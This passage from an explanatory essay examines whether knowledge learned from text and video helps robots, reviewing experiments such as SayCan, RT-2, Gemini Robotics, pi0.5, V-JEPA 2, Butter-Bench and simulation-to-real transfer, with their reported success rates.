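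An agent that acts through other people depends on what they are willing to do and what they report back. E-mail is too slow for a task like catching a falling glass. Feedback is slow too, since a laboratory test can take days, while a robot's sensors respond in a fraction of a second. These limits are a good reason to want a body for tasks such as nursing or plumbing. But slow feedback tends to make abstract knowledge more valuable, because an agent that can make only a few attempts has to rule out most bad ideas in advance.

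### Simulated worlds that still fit the argument

A simple agent gains almost nothing from abstract knowledge in some simulations, such as the empty grid, where most sequences of moves end in the same few places. Another example is the balancing task that many reinforcement learning courses start with, in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. A short formula that combines four measurements is enough to do this, and knowing more about carts or poles would not help the agent do better.

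Knowledge can also be irrelevant to an agent's environment. Knowing that containers hold liquids helps in Minecraft but not in LS20, which has no liquids. Many other general rules are useful to the LS20 player, so someone who tested it only on facts about kitchens would wrongly conclude that it can't use abstractions.

The argument fits best where the task never changes and practice is unlimited. An agent with four moves that can walk through the same small maze a million times, and is judged only on its last attempt, can memorize the route. General knowledge about mazes might help it learn the route sooner, but would not make the route shorter. Giving the agent legs with a dozen joints would make walking harder to learn, but would not make that knowledge much more useful. The knowledge would be much more useful if every attempt used a new maze, even if the agent still had only four moves.

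## Robots that take their abstractions from language and vision models

A language model can learn from text alone that a sponge soaks up spills. Since 2022, engineers have connected such models to robots, which shows whether knowledge acquired without a body helps a machine that has one. Some of their experiments keep the robot the same and change only what its controlling model has learned, so they come close to measuring how much that knowledge helps.

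### Choosing from a list of skills

In 2022 Michael Ahn and colleagues at Google presented SayCan, in which the language model PaLM directed a one-armed robot on wheels in an office kitchen. The 2018 robot that learned its own symbols had to work out which facts its skills depended on, but SayCan's robot got that kind of knowledge from text. The robot had 551 skills with names such as "find a sponge", and could estimate from its camera image how likely each was to succeed.

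Suppose someone tells the robot, "I spilled my drink, can you help?" PaLM doesn't write a plan freely. Instead, the system goes through the skills and asks how probable each name would be as the next line of a plan. It then computes

$$\text{score}(k) = P(\text{name of } k \mid \text{request, steps so far}) \times P(k \text{ succeeds} \mid \text{situation now})$$

and carries out the skill $k$ with the highest score. PaLM might give "pick up the sponge" a probability of 0.5 and "find a sponge" 0.3. If no sponge is in view, the chances of success might be 0.02 and 0.9, so the scores are 0.01 and 0.27, and the robot goes looking for a sponge. The system adds that step to the plan and repeats the calculation until "done" gets the highest score.

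Ahn and colleagues tried 101 requests in a copy of the kitchen. They also ran tests with a smaller language model, FLAN, in place of PaLM, and tested PaLM's planning without the estimates of success.

| Version | Suitable plan (%) | Request completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM with estimates of success | 84 | 74 |
| FLAN with estimates of success | 70 | 61 |
| PaLM without them | 67 | not tested |

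The first two rows have the same robot and the same skills, so the better language model alone raised the share of completed requests by 13 points. PaLM's advantage came from training on text, but the last row shows that it had no information about what this robot could do from where it stood. In the real kitchen, the robot completed only 60% of requests, although its plans were almost as good as before.

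SayCan can't show whether such a planner would help a simpler robot. People had also chosen and named all the skills, so PaLM received a list of useful actions and had to put them in order.

### Writing out the movements

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and directly outputs the robot's movements. Google DeepMind's RT-2, which Anthony Brohan and colleagues presented in 2023, made this design widely known. RT-2 started as a model that answers questions about pictures.

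A command to RT-2's robot arm consists mainly of seven numbers: three for how far to move the gripper, three for how far to turn it and one for how wide to open it. The researchers rounded each number to one of 256 levels and represented each level by a symbol in the model's vocabulary. They could then treat each step of a human demonstration as a question and answer, with an image and an instruction as the question and a short string of symbols as the answer. They trained the model on a mixture of these examples and ordinary pictures and text from the web. When RT-2 runs, it outputs a string, software turns the string into a movement, and the camera supplies the next image.

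The seven numbers allow $256^7$ commands, or about $7 \times 10^{16}$, yet the model generates a command the same way it generates a sentence. Its predecessor, RT-1, was trained on the same demonstrations but on far less material from the web.

| Success rate (%) | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms |
|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | 92 | 32 |
| RT-2 | 91 | 62 |

The web material made no difference to familiar tasks but nearly doubled success when a task involved something new. One would expect the same of an agent in a maze, which gains little from general knowledge if the maze never changes. The robot arm was the same throughout, so the benefit depended on the variety of the tasks.

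RT-1 and RT-2 also differed in design and size, so Brohan and colleagues trained a smaller version of RT-2 from scratch on robot data alone. It succeeded in 9% of the unfamiliar cases. The same network succeeded in 42% when it was first trained on web data, and in 44% when its robot training also included web data. The gap between 9% and 42% probably overstates the benefit of web data, because a network that large learns poorly from so few demonstrations. RT-1, which was much smaller, succeeded in 32%.

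RT-2 could use what it had learned from other people's pictures and text on the web to work out that a rock would serve as a hammer, and then pick it up. But Brohan and colleagues found that web training gave the robot no new movements, so it could use only those in its demonstrations. This fits the finding that language models agree with people least about movement.

### Language between the plan and the movement

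Current systems often combine the two designs. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a planner that divides a task into steps and an action model that carries them out. To pack a suitcase for London, the planner can look up the itinerary and the weather forecast and send the action model the instruction to pack the rain jacket. Before moving, the action model may break this step down into "pick up the rain jacket from the wardrobe" and then "move the gripper to the left".

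The researchers tested the action model with and without these written thoughts on longer tasks, such as sorting clothes by colour. The robots got considerably further with them. "Move the gripper to the left" is an abstraction because it leaves out the joint angles. The result is fairly direct evidence that a robot can use an abstraction expressed in words, because the robot and the trained model were the same in both conditions. But writing the thoughts also gives the model more computation before each movement, and the test doesn't separate that from the benefit of the words.

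Physical Intelligence, an American company, used a similar arrangement in its 2025 model π0.5, which generates a short text instruction for itself and then the next second of movement. The company tested it on chores such as clearing up a kitchen. A version trained without web data did about as well on whole chores, but it was worse at following instructions about kinds of object missing from the robot data. As with RT-2, web data helped mainly when something was new.

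The company also tried other ways of choosing the short instructions. Letting GPT-4 choose them without any training on robot data worked worst, which suggests that general knowledge has to be fitted to a particular robot before it is much use. Another version learned from the instructions during training but did not write them when it acted, and it did nearly as well as the complete system. Nachum and colleagues had found something similar with their simulated four-legged robot, which did not need a hierarchy after learning from the experience of an agent that had one.

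### Whether a skill belongs to one body

Skills recorded on one robot can help another with a different body, which suggests that the abstractions involved don't depend on a particular body. In 2023 a large group of laboratories tested this by pooling more than a million recorded attempts from 22 kinds of robot into a collection called Open X-Embodiment. They trained RT-2 on a selection of the data and tested it on Google's robot, using skills that appeared in recordings of a smaller arm but not in those of Google's robot. Success rose from 27% to 76%. Without the smaller arm's recordings it was 43%, so much of the improvement came from them.

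The laboratories had made the transfer easier by describing every command as a movement of the gripper. This description leaves out how many joints an arm has and how long its segments are, so the researchers had supplied one important abstraction and the network had to learn the rest.

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* used three robots: a pair of small tabletop arms called ALOHA, a pair of larger Franka arms, and Apptronik's humanoid, Apollo. The researchers tested each robot on tasks that appeared only in another robot's training data. Models trained on data from a single robot did poorly. The model trained on data from all three completed some of these tasks, and the humanoid could perform skills that appeared only in ALOHA's data.

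The humanoid gained the most from the other robots' data, but it also had the least data of its own, so its larger gain may not mean that complex bodies benefit most from shared knowledge. A training method designed to align the three bodies helped the humanoid less than it helped the arms, possibly because the humanoid resembles them so little.

Newer models need some practice on each new robot, but less than before. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) reports success rates on two robots that were not in the model's main training. The table shows the results with the smallest and largest amounts of data per task.

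| Success rate (%) | Older model, least data | Older model, most data | Newer model, least data | Newer model, most data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SO101, a low-cost arm | 0.0 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 53.3 |
| Dexmate, a larger two-armed robot | 13.3 | 33.3 | 24.4 | 75.6 |

Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, says the usual requirement is a few hours of data and fewer than 200 examples. But even the newer model mostly failed when it had the least data. A robot evidently still has to learn something about its own arms and sensors, however much its model has learned from other robots. The newer model differs from the older one in several ways, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from other robots' experience.

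The transferred knowledge seems to help most when conditions change. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes a model trained on ALOHA and then adapted to the Franka arms, where it solved 63% of its tasks on average. On the tasks it was trained on, it did about as well as a specialist model trained for each one. When the researchers changed the objects, the starting positions or the look of the scene, it did much better than the specialist.

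Human hands differ even more from a robot's gripper. In late 2025 Simar Kareer and colleagues at Physical Intelligence added videos of people to π0.5's training and recorded their hand positions as if they were robot commands. In one task, the robot data showed how to put eggs in a carton, but only the videos showed eggs sorted by colour. Across several such tasks, the videos roughly doubled the robot's performance, but they helped only if the model had already learned from a wide variety of robots and places.

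A human hand and a two-fingered gripper share hardly any motor commands, so whatever carried over from the videos must leave out most of the detail of both, as the instruction "put the brown eggs together" does. This is good evidence that such an abstraction isn't specific to one body, but it doesn't show that an agent could acquire it with no body anywhere in its history, because all the recordings show someone or something moving real objects.

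### Learning from video before moving

*Embodied AI Agents*, an overview from Meta, argues that models that predict the next word or pixel are poorly suited to planning because they use their capacity on details, miss information that planning requires, and make up steps when prompted for a plan. Meta's V-JEPA 2, which Mahmoud Assran and colleagues presented in 2025, is designed to leave out such details from the start.

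V-JEPA 2 learned from more than a million hours of video without performing any actions. Researchers hid parts of the videos and trained the model to predict a compressed description of the missing parts rather than their pixels. The model learned how to form these descriptions at the same time. They can leave out details that no one could predict, such as the exact movement of every leaf in the wind.

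The researchers then kept the trained part fixed and added a second network, which learned from under 62 hours of robot recordings how an arm's movements change the description. To control an arm, the system receives a picture of the goal. It predicts the results of many short sequences of movements, compares each result with the goal and refines the best sequences. It carries out only the first movement of the final sequence and then plans again.

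V-JEPA 2 was tested on Franka arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of its training data. It picked up a cup and put it elsewhere in 80% of attempts, and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, a vision-language-action model, succeeded in 15% and 10%. The two systems differ in too many ways for this comparison to show how much watching video helped. V-JEPA 2 also took about 16 seconds to plan each movement, and people had to give it pictures of the intermediate stages of these tasks. Still, it learned almost everything it knew about how objects look and move from watching video, and a few days' worth of robot recordings was enough to connect that knowledge to an arm.

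### Moravec's paradox in 2026

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that computers could match adults at draughts or intelligence tests far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He argued that evolution has refined perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and only seems hard because people are not very good at it. If he was right, it would be easier to give a robot abstractions than a capable body, which is the opposite of what the argument for complex bodies assumes.

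The paradox is weaker than it was but has not gone away. Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 in November 2026. The Chinese technology publication 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) gives these results:

| Task | Earlier model (%) | Gemini Robotics 2.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Serving pastries with tongs | 5 | 100 |
| Closing the lid of a toolbox | 0 | 93 |
| Taking down a hanging cup and putting it on a table | 29 | 75 |
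| Untying a ribbon bow | 0 | 70 |
| Hanging up a cardigan | 0 | 62 |
| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan | 0 | 52 |
| Folding trousers | 0 | 40 |

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* claims "human-level dexterity", but its robot fails to fold a pair of trousers three times in five, and few adults would fail that often. Compared with Claude's proofs about software, this result still shows the contrast Moravec described between machines' abstract reasoning and their physical skill.

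Scarce data may be a better explanation than evolution. People rarely record how hard they grip things, so robots have far less data to learn from than language models do. If that is the main cause, robots should improve quickly as companies collect more data, and the jump from 0% to 93% on the toolbox is consistent with that. But newer models also have better designs, so the improvement doesn't settle which explanation is right.

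More complex hands have so far been harder to control. humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* collects the company's figures for the previous model, from July 2026. A robot with a five-fingered hand that can move in 22 independent ways unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts but screwed one in only 36% of the time. It sealed a plastic bag in 40% of attempts and tied a rubbish bag in 44%. Robots with simple grippers scored between 74% and 90% on picking and placing, sorting tools and precise insertion. The tasks differ, so these figures don't prove that grippers are better, but they do show that a more versatile body doesn't automatically make the same model perform better.

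A robot that fails to screw in a bulb usually knows that bulbs screw in but can't control its fingers well enough to do it. More abstract knowledge would help it little until that control improved. According to the argument, knowledge can change little about what simple simulated agents do. The same can be true of a present-day humanoid, because it can't reliably carry out what it knows.

Part of the trouble is the lack of touch sensing. Google DeepMind lists text, images and the robot's readings of its own posture as the inputs to its On-Device 2 model. A person holding a wet glass feels it start to slip, while a robot with only these inputs has to see it move. Unfamiliar homes also cause problems. Physical Intelligence reported that π0.5 sometimes couldn't open drawers with unfamiliar handles, and that it could stray from its task and open and close the same drawer several times. Google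 DeepMind also lists tasks unlike those in training, and robots with many joints, as known weaknesses of On-Device 2.

Factories are more predictable. In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, Apollo took metal brackets from bins and put them in the right order for the cars on the line. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports a 96% success rate and notes that the company did not give the number of trials or the duration. If the 96% applies to each bracket, the chance of placing 20 in a row without a mistake is $0.96^{20}$, or about 44%. Long tasks are a problem for a robot even when each step is nearly reliable.

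### Language models in charge of simple robots

Most of these robots have arms, so they provide little evidence of how much knowledge a simple physical body can use. Butter-Bench, which the company Andon Labs published in October 2025, put general language models in control of a robot vacuum cleaner. The models could drive and turn it, send it to places on a map, take pictures and write messages. The overall job was to respond when someone asked for butter, which meant finding the delivery, working out which bag probably contained butter, noticing if the person had moved, and waiting until the person had taken the butter.

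The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40% of the tasks, while people controlling the robot averaged 95%. The robot had very few actions, yet its success depended heavily on what controlled it. A version of Gemini that Google had trained to reason about physical scenes scored lower than the general version.

Abstract knowledge doesn't explain the whole difference. The models often failed to keep track of space, and one turned round so many times that it could no longer work out its position. All of them could presumably have stated that butter needs to stay cold. The models are also at least a year old, and those of late 2026 are much stronger, so the 40% is out of date as a measure of what AI can do. The result for people doesn't depend on the year, and it is more relevant here because it shows that a competent mind can do well with only a vacuum cleaner's few commands.

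In Anthropic's Project Fetch, from the same autumn, people rather than the language model were in charge of the robot. Eight employees with little robotics experience formed two teams of four, and each team tried to get a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude. That team completed seven of the eight tasks, while the other completed six, and it took about half as long on the tasks that both completed. Claude helped most with connecting a computer to the robot and its sensors. Two teams are too few to measure the benefit precisely, but the project is an example of a system with no body, which acted only by writing text and code, using general knowledge to help get a physical robot working sooner.

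### Practice in simulation and in the real world

If robots lack physical experience, they might get it in a simulation, where falls do no damage and a thousand copies can practise at once. But simulated physics differs from real physics, and the difference can make a policy fail when it moves to a real machine. paoloai argues in *Stop Simulating, Start Experiencing* that engineers will never finish closing this gap. For example, a robot that learned in a simulated kitchen with matt cupboards might drop mugs in homes with glossy ones, because reflections make it misjudge distances. If engineers then add glossy surfaces to the simulation, a new kind of lighting might cause the next failure.

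The proposed alternative is a real house with movable furniture, where robots would learn in roughly the same order as animals. They would first discover how their own bodies move, then handle objects without a set task, and only later use tools, combine skills and work with people. Simulation would still help design the hardware.

The mug example is persuasive about simulation, but it also applies to the practice house, since a robot that has encountered only matt cupboards there would have the same trouble with glossy ones. Variety in training protects against this, and a simulation can provide it easily. paoloai also gives a table in which robots trained by remote control beat robots trained in simulation at every task (60–75% to 5–15% for tools), but cites no source for it.

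Another piece of evidence in the essay points the other way. Stephen James and colleagues (2019) trained a robot to grasp in simulation, added 5,000 real grasps, and matched a system that had needed 580,000 real ones. paoloai cites this study but mistakenly says the 580,000 grasps were simulated. The experiment shows that simulation can replace most real practice at grasping, though the 5,000 real grasps improved the results a good deal.

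A third experiment that paoloai cites also supports mixing simulated and real demonstrations. A robot that learned from 2,000 simulated demonstrations and 10 real ones succeeded 70% of the time, and adding 40 real ones raised this to 90%. Each real demonstration helped far more than each simulated one. But the robot had the simulated ones in both cases, so the comparison doesn't show that the real ones alone would have been enough.

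Google DeepMind ran more than 90% of the trials during the development of Gemini Robotics 1.5 in a simulator, after matching its physics and appearance to real scenes. Versions of the model ranked in much the same order in the simulator as on real robots, so the simulator was good enough for choosing between them. 智东西 reports that for Gemini Robotics 2.5, the general-purpose model Gemini 4 Argon turned images of real places into simulated environments and generated thousands of practice runs in them. It also analyzed videos of failed attempts and suggested what had gone wrong.

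The best evidence that real experience helps comes from robots that learn from their own mistakes. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence let a successor to π0.5 practise on real robots, learn which of its attempts had gone well and take corrections from people. On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled how much work it finished per hour and roughly halved its failures. One robot then made espresso drinks for 13 hours. It had to learn through practice how to lock a filter into that particular espresso machine quickly and almost every time, but it didn't have to learn that way what coffee is or that a cup holds liquid.
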